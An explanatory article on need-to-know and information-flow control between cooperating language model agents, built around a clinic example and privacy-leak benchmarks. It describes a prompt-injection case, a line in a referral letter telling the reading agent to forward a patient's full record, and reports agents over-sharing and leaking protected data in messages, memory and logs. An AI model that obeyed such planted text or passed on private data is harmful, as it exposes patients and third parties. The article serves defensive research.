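# Compartmentalization and need-to-know between cooperating language model agents

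## How a fact travels between cooperating agents

Compartmentalization means dividing information among the people or programs that share a task, so that none of them holds all of it. Under the need-to-know rule, participants receive a fact only if their part of the task requires it. Governments have applied this rule to people for decades. Developers now face the same problem with agents built on large language models. These programs pass work to one another in ordinary prose and often include more information than the work requires.

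The need-to-know rule developed in classified military work. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, from the National Counterintelligence Center, quotes the wartime atomic bomb project's two conditions for sharing information. A person had to need the information to do the job, and could have only the amount "necessary for him to execute his function." The policy had drawbacks. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier, and that scientists had failed to put two and two together "because the two two's were in a different compartment." The policy also did not stop leaks, and the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014).

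In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out a software version of need-to-know, the principle of least privilege. It holds that every program and user should run with the fewest permissions the job needs. They gave the military need-to-know rule as an example, but their main argument was that limiting a program's permissions limits the damage it can do by accident. They also described the harder problem of controlling what a program does with a file's contents once it has permission to read them. For example, a tax adviser properly receives a client's income figures but must not pass them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. Few computer systems in 1975 could enforce that kind of restriction, and those that could did so incompletely. A language model agent is always in the tax adviser's position, because its job is to read information and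 then write to others about it.

### Agents and their contexts

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a calendar, a database or an e-mail account, and runs it in a loop. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) describe this loop in *Agents That Know Too Much*. The model reasons about a goal, chooses an action and observes the outcome, then repeats these steps until the task is done. When the model writes a request to use a tool, a surrounding program recognizes the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

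A model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next output. It contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, the agent's own earlier steps and everything the tools have returned, all in one sequence.

For bigger tasks, an orchestrator often divides the work among several subagents, giving each one part. LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building agents, documents a typical arrangement in which the orchestrator calls a subagent as it would any other tool. The subagent works in its own context and reports only to the orchestrator, which by default receives just the subagent's final message. The developer decides what the subagent starts with. In the default mode, "isolated", it receives the task description and nothing else from the conversation. In "fork" mode, it receives the orchestrator's standing instructions and full message history, including tool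 calls.

A fork hands over every fact in that history. Isolation is much better for secrecy, but the term is not a security claim. LangChain offers this mode to keep the details of every subtask from filling up the main conversation. The orchestrator still writes the task description in free prose and can include any information it has.

### A clinic's front desk

Take a clinic that runs its front desk this way. The orchestrator holds five facts about a patient, Ana Ruiz: her name, her phone number, the times when she is free, her insurance number, and her diagnosis, which is hepatitis C. It has three subagents. A scheduler finds a slot and texts the patient to confirm it, a billing agent checks that the insurer will pay, and a letter writer drafts the appointment letter. Ruiz needs a follow-up visit, and the orchestrator writes to the scheduler:

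> Please book a follow-up for Ana Ruiz (555-0142). She was just diagnosed with hepatitis C and is nervous about starting treatment, so the earliest slot would be best. She can do Tuesday before noon or Thursday after 3 p.m. Her insurance number is HX-20417, in case the booking form asks for it.

The scheduler can do its job with that message. It can do the job just as well with this one:

> Book a 30-minute follow-up visit for Ana Ruiz. She is free on Tuesday before noon and on Thursday after 3 p.m. Text the confirmation to 555-0142. Reply with the date and time. If neither day has an opening, reply "no opening" and stop.

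There is a decent reason to include each surplus item in the longer message. The diagnosis explains the hurry, and the insurance number might save a second exchange. A conscientious human receptionist could easily have written the same message. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks inside teams of agents, describes similar oversharing in an audit of real healthcare workflows. A scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation with no unnecessary patient data, but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent.

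Good practice in delegation seems to favour the longer message. Anthropic, in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), recommends that an orchestrator give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The company had first tried short instructions, which failed. When told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The advice is sound, and it conflicts with need-to-know less than it appears to. Of the two messages to the scheduler, the minimal one is more exact about the task, since it specifies the length of the visit, the form of the reply and what to do on failure. It is brief only about the patient. An orchestrator that has only learned to be thorough has no particular reason to limit what it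 says about the patient, so somebody has to set that limit.

### Telling an agent to ignore what it has read

If one agent sends another a whole record and adds "do not mention the diagnosis," the diagnosis can still affect the wording of a letter or appear in a summary three steps later. A model computes each next word from its entire context, which includes both the diagnosis and the instruction. The instruction makes some outputs less likely, perhaps much less likely, but nothing in an ordinary model prevents the diagnosis from influencing the words that follow.

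El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a privacy instruction on tasks they had picked to invite disclosure, with no attacker present. The instruction reduced the share of runs that leaked information in the final answer to the user from 48% to 19%, but the share that leaked it in shared memory or messages between agents only fell from 31% to 29%.

Their teams each had one coordinator and one worker, running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are old by late 2026. Current models may well obey better, but the clinic would still be relying on a prediction that the model will keep disregarding a fact it has in front of it. The clinic would have to make that prediction again for each new model and task. If the fact is left out of the message instead, anyone can confirm that by reading the message.

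### The channels

A channel is any path by which information leaves an agent's context. El Yagoubi and colleagues list seven, and the clinic has all of them.

| Channel | At the clinic | Does the patient see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | "Your visit is on Thursday at 3:30 p.m." | Yes |
| Inter-agent messages | The orchestrator's instructions to the scheduler, and the reply | No |
| Tool arguments | What the scheduler types into the calendar service | No |
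| Tool results | The record that the patient database returns | No |
| Shared memory | Notes that any of the agents can read later | No |
| Logs | The running record of each agent's steps | No |
| Files | The letter, its drafts, a billing spreadsheet | Only what the clinic sends out |

The user, then, normally sees one of the seven and perhaps part of another. El Yagoubi and colleagues divide the seven differently. They call inter-agent messages and shared memory "internal" and the rest "external", meaning that the data crosses the edge of the system, where conventional security tools can inspect it. A log is external by this definition, even though the patient will never read it.

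Tool results can expose unnecessary data before any agent writes a message, as when a database returns a whole row to an agent that needed only a phone number. Shared memory can outlast the task, so a note about Ruiz may appear next month in a session about someone else. Logs often include the model's written reasoning, so they may preserve a diagnosis that an agent mentioned while deciding to keep it out of a calendar entry. The categories also overlap. Where subagents run as tools, as in LangChain's design, a delegation message is also a tool argument and the reply is a tool result, so an auditor has to decide how to count them.

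Facts travel upwards too. Suppose the billing agent replies that the insurer will pay and adds that Ruiz owes money from last year. The orchestrator now has a sixth fact. Because it routes all messages between the agents, it can mention the debt in its instructions to the letter writer, even though nobody at the clinic decided that the letter writer should know about it.

El Yagoubi and colleagues count this as a leak, even though all four agents belong to the clinic and no outsider has read anything. They distinguish confidentiality, which keeps outsiders out, from data minimization, which limits sharing even among trusted insiders, and they treat a failure of minimization as a leak. Readers who care only about outsiders should interpret the results with this strict standard in mind. The standard makes practical sense because messages and memory end up in storage, where a hosting company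 or a later intruder can reach them, and every additional agent that holds the diagnosis has tools and logs that could expose it. El Yagoubi and colleagues also cite the "minimum necessary" standard in HIPAA, the American health privacy statute, and Article 25 of the EU's data protection regulation, both of which they read as limiting internal use as well as disclosure.

### Over-sharing, injection and inference

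The over-full message to the scheduler is a case of over-sharing, which can happen without an attacker. The orchestrator included the diagnosis because it had it and it seemed relevant. In tests by El Yagoubi and colleagues, inter-agent messages leaked about as often in benign runs as in runs under attack. Similarly, Manhattan Project security officers found that carelessness or ignorance caused most of the leaks of classified information they traced. Over-sharing is also the easiest failure to overlook, because the task succeeds.

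Injection does need an attacker, an outsider who plants instructions in the documents, web pages or messages that agents read. Suppose an attacker adds a line near the bottom of a referral letter to the clinic, asking the reader to forward the patient's full record to a certain address "for verification". The orchestrator has to read referral letters, so the planted line enters the same context as the clinic's own instructions. If the model acts on it, the attacker has redirected an agent that already holds the secret. In a team, the damage can spread because a subverted agent can question the other agents. Lahjouji and Colaco describe how such an agent could gather, over many messages, information that no single message reveals.

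With inference, no agent sends the secret. The scheduler books Ruiz with a liver specialist, and the billing agent obtains approval for a twelve-week course of antiviral tablets. Each agent needs the fact it has, and neither fact names the disease. But if both agents write their notes to shared memory, the letter writer can combine them and conclude that Ruiz has hepatitis C. Lahjouji and Colaco use "inference" only for a deduction from a single response and call this case, which requires combining two or more, "compositional leakage". They judge composition to be the risk most specific to agents and the one that step-by-step controls address least. In this example, a guard that inspected each note separately would approve both.

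### Explicit and implicit flow

Security researchers call a flow explicit when the content of a message carries the information. The sentence about hepatitis C in the long message to the scheduler is an explicit flow, and it would still be one if the orchestrator had written "a viral liver infection" instead.

An implicit flow reveals information through an agent's choice of action. Suppose the orchestrator asks the billing agent for advance approval only when a patient has hepatitis C, because the drugs are expensive. The request, "Obtain advance approval for HX-20417," contains no medical information, so a filter that searched it for diagnoses would find nothing. But a billing agent that has the clinic's procedures in its context can infer the diagnosis from the request's arrival. It can also conclude that patients for whom no such request arrives do not have hepatitis C. Editing the message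 cannot prevent these inferences, because they depend on whether the request is sent. The clinic would have to make the orchestrator behave the same way whatever the diagnosis, for instance by requesting approval for every patient, and the billing agent would then spend most of its time on unnecessary approvals.

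## Writing down which agent may know what

A program cannot enforce "share only what the task requires" until somebody decides what each task requires. Anderson, Stajano and Lee illustrate the problem in *Security Policies*, a survey of computer security rule systems, with an invented company policy that limits data to those with a "need-to-know". They write that such policies are common but of little value to an engineer, because they leave open who determines the need and how. The clinic can settle this with a table of what each agent may know.

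| Fact about Ruiz | Orchestrator | Scheduler | Billing agent | Letter writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phone number | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Times she is free | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Insurance number | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Diagnosis | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Each "yes" needs a reason. The billing agent gets the free times because the insurer approves visits for particular dates. The letter writer gets the diagnosis because this clinic wants its letters to explain how to prepare for treatment. A clinic that sent plain appointment letters would put "no" for that entry.

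Someone also has to be responsible for the table. The British Medical Association's 1996 policy for clinical records, which Anderson and colleagues describe, puts one clinician in charge of each record. Only that clinician may change the list of people who can read it, and the clinician must tell the patient who is on the list.

A plain "yes" is still too generous, since a scheduler that properly holds the phone number could copy it into a note that every agent reads. Purpose-based access control, a technique from database research that Lahjouji and Colaco describe, checks each access against the purpose for which the data was collected. With a purpose and a channel added, the scheduler's entry becomes:

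> Phone number: scheduler, to confirm this visit, only as an argument to the text-message tool.

A program can easily check the channel from which tool receives the number, but it can't determine the agent's purpose that way. If the agent declares its own purpose, the declaration may be false. It is safer to fix the purpose when the task is created and have ordinary code compare it with the table. Lahjouji and Colaco cite benchmarks in which even strong models handled conflicting permissions poorly.

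### Labels and the join

An agent can write one sentence that draws on several rows of the table. A label is a mark attached to data that records who may read it or how far its origin is trusted. To be useful, labels need a rule for what happens when data with different labels is combined.

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplied that rule. Her model has a finite set of labels and an ordering, written A → B, which means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. It also has an operation called the join, written A ⊕ B, which gives the label for anything derived from both A and B. The join meets two conditions:

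- A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B, so the combined label is at least as strict as each input's.
- If A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C, so the combined label is no stricter than it has to be.

Labels with such an ordering and join, plus a lowest label for public data, form a lattice. The ordering is also transitive, so if A may flow to B and B may flow to C, then A may flow to C. A sequence of steps is therefore secure whenever each step is secure, so a checker can examine one message at a time.

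Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a version that suits the clinic, in which the label is simply the set of authorized readers. A smaller set is a stricter label, and the join is the intersection of the sets. For a message that mentions both Ruiz's free times and her diagnosis, the calculation runs:

- Free times: {orchestrator, scheduler, billing agent}
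- Diagnosis: {orchestrator, letter writer}
- Both together: {orchestrator, scheduler, billing agent} ∩ {orchestrator, letter writer} = {orchestrator}

Three agents may read the times and two may read the diagnosis, but only the orchestrator may read "hepatitis C follow-up, Tuesday before noon". The letter writer may not receive that sentence, even though it already has the diagnosis. The sets list only agents because Ruiz may read everything about herself. The British Medical Association's policy applies the same rule to paper-like records. Information derived from record A may go into record B only if everyone on B's list is also on A's.

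The bookkeeping stays small. Four agents allow sixteen reader sets, but the table uses five, and combining those in every possible way adds only one more, {orchestrator}. Sandhu's 1993 tutorial, *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, describes a military lattice that used 21 of 1,024 possible labels.

Under Costa and colleagues' policy, an agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is in the data's reader set. Shared memory that all four agents can read may therefore contain Ruiz's name but not the other four facts. A log that the hosting company can read must not contain any of the five.

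The rule can keep an agent from getting information it needs. The scheduler picks Thursday at 3:30 from Ruiz's free times, so the appointment inherits their label, and the letter writer is not allowed to learn the date that belongs in its letter. The clinic could have the letter writer leave a blank for the orchestrator to fill, or somebody could deliberately relax the appointment's label, which is called declassification. The problem is worse for the orchestrator, because its context contains all five facts. If a system labelled the orchestrator's output by its whole context, the orchestrator could not write to any subagent, so systems that track labels at run time need a finer method.

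### A second label for trust

Reader sets do not help identify the instruction planted in the referral letter. That depends on who wrote the text, which an integrity label records. The simplest integrity label has two values, trusted and untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. Costa and colleagues also describe a version that lists everyone who could have written the data. The join of two such labels is their union, so the list of possible writers grows as agents combine texts, while the list of permitted readers shrinks.

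A system that tracks both integrity and confidentiality gives each piece of data a pair of labels and combines each half by its own rule. Suppose the orchestrator combines the referral letter, labelled (untrusted, {orchestrator, letter writer}), with Ruiz's free times, labelled (trusted, {orchestrator, scheduler, billing agent}). The result is labelled (untrusted, {orchestrator}), because one input is untrusted and only the orchestrator may read both. Denning's rules still apply to these pairs, because the product of two lattices is itself a lattice. Sandhu warns against using a single label for both purposes, because an agent could then read and write only data with exactly its own label.

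The reader check and the trust check catch different failures. Only the reader check stops the message that tells the scheduler too much, because everything in that message is trusted. A planted instruction to cancel Ruiz's visit discloses no secret, so stopping it requires the trust check. Costa and colleagues designed both checks for a single agent calling tools. We can infer that they also work for a team, because a delegation message sent as a tool call can go through the same checks.

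The trust check, or integrity check, makes an agent less able to complete its tasks. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) applied confidentiality and integrity labels to a single agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads while doing ordinary tasks. With the checks on, none of the attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 53% to 29%. This was mainly because the integrity check interfered with legitimate tasks that require acting on outside information. A clinic worried only about over-sharing could leave out the integrity check, but probably not if its agents read referral letters, which come from outside.

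### Levels, walls and norms

The oldest formal model, which Bell and LaPadula published in 1973 for the US Air Force, ranks information by level. A program may not read data above its own level or write data to a level below it. The ban on writing down is meant to stop a malicious program from copying a secret file somewhere public. Sandhu explains that the ban applies to programs and not to people, because an official with a secret clearance is trusted to keep secrets out of an unclassified memo. A language model agent should be treated as a program, because a planted instruction can redirect it.

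Levels work for information that is ranked, as when a company runs a public support agent alongside an internal research agent. They work badly for the clinic, because if the diagnosis ranks above the insurance number, the letter writer can read both, and if it ranks below, the billing agent can read both. The orchestrator may read everything, so it sits at the top level and may not write to any agent below it. The Pentagon had a similar problem with troop movements, which planners worked out at a high classification and then had to send out as orders at a lower one. Anderson and colleagues report that the Pentagon's system used a guard that examined each record and decided whether to release it.

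Denning's lattice includes levels as a special case, but it can also keep apart facts that have no ranking. It is the natural choice for a team whose roles stay fixed. Its main weakness is that, with fixed labels on the agents, it cannot let an agent read each of two facts but forbid it to read both together. This follows from the second condition on the join. For example, if the letter writer may read that Ruiz is seeing a liver specialist, and may read that her insurer approved antiviral tablets, then it may read the two together.

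Forbidding the pair requires a record of what each agent has already read. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) models a similar rule from finance, which bars an analyst from advising a company while holding inside knowledge of its competitor. The model groups rival companies into conflict classes. A new analyst may open any file, but after reading Oil Company A's data, the analyst may never open Oil Company B's. The analyst may still open a bank's file, because the bank competes with neither.

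An analyst could get around the wall indirectly by copying Oil Company A's figures into the bank's file, where a colleague who works for Oil Company B would find them. Brewer and Nash therefore let an analyst write to a company's file only if the analyst can read no other company's undisguised data. Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) rechecked the model with machine-verified proofs and found that the original description of write access could be interpreted in several ways. They also point out that analysts can lose write access. An agent working on the bank's file could lose the right to save its work by opening an oil company's file.

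Brewer and Nash's model suits a firm whose agents serve competing clients, provided the firm applies it at the right level. They applied their rule to each human user rather than each program, because a user could otherwise read both rivals' files through two programs. An orchestrator with one subagent per rival creates the same loophole, because each subagent sees only one client's data but both report to a single context. The firm needs a separate orchestrator for each rival, with no shared memory.

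Brewer and Nash also argued that Bell and LaPadula's model cannot correctly represent such a policy. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, replied with a lattice model that enforces it. Either way, the system has to keep track of what each user has read.

Under contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, a disclosure is appropriate if it fits the setting in which it happens. This depends on the roles of the sender and recipient and the norms for passing information between them, as well as on how secret the fact is. The billing agent may send Ruiz's insurance number to her insurer to check her cover, but sending it to a drug company's marketing department would violate the understanding on which she supplied it.

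This makes the theory a good guide for filling in the table and for handling cases the table's author did not foresee. It is much harder to use as an automated check. Lahjouji and Colaco mention efforts to crowdsource and formalize the norms so that a program could apply them. Without a formal rule, a person or a model has to judge each case.

### When the leaking agent has never seen the rule

All these models assume that whoever checks a message can consult the rule that applies to it, but between compartments they often can't. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, give the example of a company with a secret project called Titan. A research agent writes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in the Titan module. A marketing agent, whose job is to keep customers informed, reads the log and drafts an e-mail to them about the improvement. Nothing in the marketing agent's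 context indicates that the name is secret.

Instructing the marketing agent never to mention Titan tells it that there is something called Titan to hide. Likewise, an instruction not to mention hepatitis C to Ruiz would disclose her diagnosis to the scheduler. The clinic should have a general rule against mentioning any diagnosis, which avoids this problem. General rules work less well for codenames, because a codename looks like any other word.

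Wu and Gong call this kind of failure a context-fragmented violation and define it by two conditions. Let Gᵢ be everything agent i knows, including the rules it knows, and let G be the union of all the agents' knowledge. A sequence of actions is a context-fragmented violation if:

- each action passes a policy check against the Gᵢ of the agent that performs it, and
- the sequence as a whole fails the same check against G.

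They then argue that no check confined to Gᵢ can reliably detect such a violation. Imagine two companies whose marketing agents have identical knowledge. Titan is still secret at the first company, but the second announced it last month. A checker given only the marketing agent's knowledge receives the same input in both cases, so it must return the same verdict. Allowing the e-mail would leak the first company's secret, while blocking it would prevent the second company from advertising its own product.

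The argument is sound, though part of the conclusion is built into the definition, which requires every action to pass the local check. It rules out a local checker that is both safe and accurate, but not one that blocks everything doubtful, which would prevent leaks along with much legitimate work. A better model would not help, because the fact it needs is not in its context. All eight models that Wu and Gong tested committed violations in their simulated workflows.

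The checker therefore needs information from another compartment, which a label can carry. If the research agent's log had arrived with a reader set that excluded customers, the marketing agent's checker could have stopped the e-mail without being told what Titan was. But the label still reveals that the log contains something sensitive. Some military databases hid even the existence of secret entries behind cover stories. Anderson and colleagues note that people without clearance may then rely on the false entries, and that the database can end up with several inconsistent versions of the same facts.

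In Distributed Sentinel, an enforcement system proposed by Wu and Gong, the marketing agent's checker queries the research department's checker about whether the item may leave the company. It receives only a yes or a no, without the reason, so each answer reveals at most one bit. But Wu and Gong acknowledge that the leaked information accumulates over repeated queries. A checker that queried every project name it had come across could identify the secret ones from the refusals.

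### Rules that nobody wrote down

A yes-or-no query works only if some department has recorded the rule. Wu and Gong prove that if each rule is known to at least one agent, and the labels reach the checker intact, then checkers that consult one another catch everything an all-seeing checker would. They call the assumption strong but realistically achievable, and concede that it leaves out rules that exist only in unstructured documents or people's heads.

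Some of their evidence supports the optimistic view. They wrote nine rules, a register of 82 data types, and a chart of which departments may share with which. A simple program that applied all three matched the intended verdict on 197 of the 200 workflows in their benchmark. But they had also invented the workflows, so the result shows only that written rules work well when someone has written down all the rules that are needed.

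The clinic's table leaves out some things that affect a patient's privacy. An experienced receptionist may know that Ruiz's brother often picks up her phone, and so text her only the time of the visit, but no row in the table covers that. The clinic's envelopes may also have "Hepatology Department" printed on them, so anyone who sees the post can tell roughly what the table was meant to protect.

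The proof also has a gap for combinations of facts. It assumes that the agent holding a rule can apply it using its own knowledge. Suppose the scheduler holds a rule against disclosing a liver appointment together with an antiviral approval, but only the billing agent knows about the approval. Although the rule is written down, neither agent can tell that it applies. The assumption has to cover the facts that trigger a rule as well as the rule itself.

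The British Medical Association's experience suggests when the assumption is reasonable. Earlier attempts to write one policy for a patient's whole record had proved too difficult because different groups of staff could see different parts of it. The Association redefined a record as all the information about a person that shares one access list, then wrote a policy based on what good doctors already did. Anderson and colleagues report that a system in several British hospitals broadly complied with this policy. The Association could draw on medicine's long-established rules of confidentiality, but a company that gives agents a new kind of work may have no established practice to copy.

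When no rule covers a fact, the clinic can at least choose whether to err by sharing too little or too much. For example, the table has no row for the debt that the billing agent discovered. If unlisted facts go to nobody, the missing row delays a message, and somebody will probably complain and add the row. If unlisted facts go to everybody, all the agents learn about the debt, and probably nobody notices the mistake. Neither default would help with the envelope, because nobody had thought of it as information about Ruiz.

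## Measuring how much a team of agents leaks

The clinic's table sets out what information each agent may have. To check whether the agents follow it, the clinic has to run them on invented patients and read everything they write, not just the final answer.

### The test procedure

The tester first invents a record and decides which of its facts the task requires. El Yagoubi and colleagues built 1,000 such scenarios for AgentLeak, split evenly among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 sensitive fields, and the task requires three of them. Two specialists rated each field, and a field counted as required only if both thought it was at least probably necessary.

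The planted facts need to take different forms, because agents often reword what they pass on. AgentLeak uses unique marker strings, realistic fakes such as a card number with a valid check digit, and plain statements about a person. The tester then runs the team, records every channel, and searches the recordings in three steps:

1. Exact matching finds the planted text itself, such as "HX-20417".
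2. Structured matching finds standard formats, such as card numbers and disease codes. It would catch "B18.2", the international code for chronic hepatitis C.
3. A language model, acting as a judge, reads what remains and scores whether it conveys the protected fact in other words, as "a viral liver infection" does.

The steps that take the least computation come first, though structured matching needs care because a ticket number such as TIC-987-65-4321 appears to contain an American social security number.

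A hit counts as a leak only if the recipient wasn't allowed to have the information, so the tester has to look up the recipient. A sentence that the clinic's letter writer may receive can break the rules when it goes to the scheduler. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) keep this step separate from detection in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*. They point out that only messages and memory reads specify a receiving agent. For a log, a file or a tool argument, the tester needs a rule about the channel itself.

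In their comparison of agent frameworks, checking the hits against the rules lowered the leak rate only from 21.6% to 21.4%, because their scenarios permit very few disclosures and nearly every hit was a leak. The clinic's table permits 8 of the 15 possible pairings of a fact with a subagent, so a test that skipped this check would count many permitted disclosures as leaks.

### Calibrating the judge

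Most detections depend on the judge. On 1,000 test passages, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that exact matching caught 8% of the leaks, structured matching raised this to 18%, and adding the judge raised it to 93%. A measured leak rate is therefore only as reliable as the judge, which can be checked by comparing its verdicts with people's.

Ogundoyin and Ikram checked their judge against human labels in October 2026, in a study that reused AgentLeak's scenarios to examine how a team's layout affects leaks. Two annotators labelled a sample of passages that the first two steps had left undecided. They settled 299 cases, 32 of them leaks. The judge, Mistral-Small-24B, scored each passage from 0 to 1, and 0.50 or more counted as a leak. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that were leaks, was 0.909, and its recall, the share of leaks that it flagged, was 0.938. These rates imply that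 it flagged 33 passages, 30 of them correctly, and missed two leaks.

AgentLeak had set the threshold at 0.72. On the new sample, that threshold would have missed six of the 32 leaks instead of two, without removing any false alarms. A score of 0.72 is a number that one model produces in response to one prompt, not a 72% chance of a leak, and AgentLeak had used a different judge, Qwen-2.5-7B, on different recordings. Ogundoyin and Ikram do not isolate which change mattered, but anyone who changes the judge, the prompt or the kind of text should label a new sample and set the threshold again.

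The researchers calibrated the judge on only 32 leaks, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 98%. They also chose the threshold on the same sample they used to measure the judge, which can inflate the result, although any threshold from 0.35 to 0.60 would have given the same verdicts.

The precision figure also depends on how common leaks are. In this sample, about one passage in nine was a leak, and the judge wrongly flagged 1.1% of the clean ones. If only 1% of the clinic's passages were leaks, a judge with the same error rates would flag more clean passages than leaks. Leaks would be about that rare in a clinic that had just installed a good control, so a person should read the flagged passages before anyone reports a rate.

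AgentLeak's judge also makes errors in both directions. It misses some leaks, which is why El Yagoubi and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but it also flags 4.8% of clean passages, and one false flag is enough to count a whole run as leaking. An expert who reviewed 100 detected leaks agreed with 94, which suggests that false flags do not explain the main results.

### What AgentLeak found

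El Yagoubi and colleagues ran each scenario on five models from 2024, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. After they discarded 21 failed runs, 4,979 pairs remained. The final output exposed at least one protected field in 43.2% of the single-agent runs and in 27.2% of the team runs. Inside the team, however, messages leaked in 68.8% of runs and shared memory leaked in 46.7%.

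In 41.7% of all team runs, the final output was clean but a message or the memory contained a leak. The paper reports this as output-only audits missing 41.7% of violations, which understates the problem because only 68.9% of the runs leaked anywhere. An auditor who read only the final output would have missed about 60% of those runs.

| Model | Final output leaked | Messages leaked | Clean output, leak inside |
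|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |

Every model leaked more in messages than in its final output. Hidden leaks, where the final output was clean but data leaked internally, were most common in healthcare, at 62.4% of runs, compared with 24.6% for corporate work. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, agents put protected data into tool arguments in 62% to 86% of scenarios, and protected data appeared in logs even more often.

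The pattern is more trustworthy than the exact level. In two smaller sets of attack-free runs in the same paper, internal leak rates were only about 28% to 35%. A different mix of tasks or set-up is a likely reason for the difference. The paper attributes it to the attacks in the main test, but that cannot be right, because messages leaked in 69.3% of that test's attack-free runs.

Ogundoyin and Ikram show that the leak rate can depend heavily on the framework, the software that connects the agents. When they changed only the framework and kept the model, scenarios and detector fixed, the leak rate ranged from 0.3% with Google ADK to 43% with AutoGen. Among the cases that could be checked, agents had passed on the correct value in 87% with AutoGen but only 36% with LlamaIndex. Garbled values did not explain the gap in leak rates between frameworks, but without this check, a team that garbles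 information can appear to be keeping it secret.

### Whether sharing inside the team is a leak

Whether a team of two agents leaks more than a single agent depends on what counts as a leak. The team leaked less when only the final output was counted (27.2% against 43.2%), but more when messages and memory were included (68.9% against 43.2%). Part of this reversal comes from the setup, because a single agent has nobody to send messages to. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that the team's lower leakage in the final output may be partly due to its more structured instructions.

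They count any sharing beyond what the task requires, which is not necessarily a breach. A clinic that trusts all its agents and secures its logs could reasonably treat the 68.8% as sloppy practice, but the figure should worry a clinic whose agents read letters from strangers.

The result would also mean less if the agents had needed the extra facts. To test this, the researchers built a filter that masked every field outside the allowed set in messages and memory. Over 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, so the agents evidently didn't need most of what they had been sharing. In 50 scenarios with a stricter setting that blocked all sensitive data, the completion rate dropped to between 35% and 65%.

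Two details of the scoring make the headline figure hard to interpret. A run counts as leaking if it exposes any one forbidden field, so exposing a phone number counts the same as exposing a complete medical history. The paper is also inconsistent about what is forbidden. Its formal definition exempts the fields that the task requires, but a list of definitions elsewhere in the paper treats all the sensitive data as unauthorized inside the team. Under the second definition, some of the counted leaks would be messages that the task requires.

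People do not fully agree on the right answers either. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) built 265 scenarios in which several employees share one system of agents, and labelled each fact by whether the task calls for it and which employees may see it. Human reviewers agreed with 86.5% of the labels about the task and 80.6% of those about the employees. Because reviewers disputed nearly one in five of the labels about employees, a difference of a few points between two systems may be weak evidence of which one leaks less.

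### Agents that have only their own department's rules

In April 2026, Wu and Gong measured how often agents in their simulated company break rules they have never seen. Each of 17 agents received a prompt with its own department's data rules and no others. For example, the human resources agent was told that salaries are confidential, but the engineering agent was not. Tool results had no labels. The agents were then told to carry out 160 workflows that would break a company rule and 40 that would not.

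The eight models differed widely in how many of the forbidden workflows they carried out. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 13.8% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.2%, GPT-4.1 40.6%, GPT-5.4 83.8% and GPT-5.4-mini 97.5%. GPT-5.4 had about twice the violation rate of the older GPT-4.1, so newer models were not necessarily more careful. On workflows that combined harmless-looking facts into a sensitive conclusion, every model except Opus had a violation rate of 60% to 85%.

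The agents did not have the rules they broke, so these figures show what a model does when it is unsure whether it may share something, not that models disobey rules. Opus may have refused more often because it noticed that the data looked sensitive, or because it was reluctant in general. A buyer comparing models therefore also needs to know how often each one completes the legitimate workflows. For the best models, violations nearly disappeared when the data stayed within one department, which suggests that agents use the rules they have.

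### Whether it is enough to ask for discretion

A model can recognize that information is sensitive and still leak it. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 493 cases in which an agent had to complete a task, such as writing an e-mail, from material that included something private. The prompt included an instruction to be discreet. When the researchers asked the model directly whether an item was sensitive, it answered correctly 98.0% of the time, but when it carried out the task, it leaked private details in 33.1% of cases. Its written reasoning at least partly explains the leaks, because it focused on how to finish the task and rarely mentioned privacy.

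PrivacyChecker reduces leaks by having the model judge what to share when it writes a message. Before answering, the model lists each piece of information it might share, along with the sender, the recipient, the person concerned and the reason for sharing. It then marks each item as acceptable or not and writes the message accordingly. With this method, GPT-4o's leak rate fell to 8.3%, but its helpfulness score also fell, from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3.

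When the verdicts were not written down, the leak rate of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, rose from 15.9% to 30.6%. Even when they were, 36 leaks remained with another model, DeepSeek-R1. In 18 of them the model had wrongly judged the item acceptable, and in 11 it had judged correctly but disclosed the item anyway.

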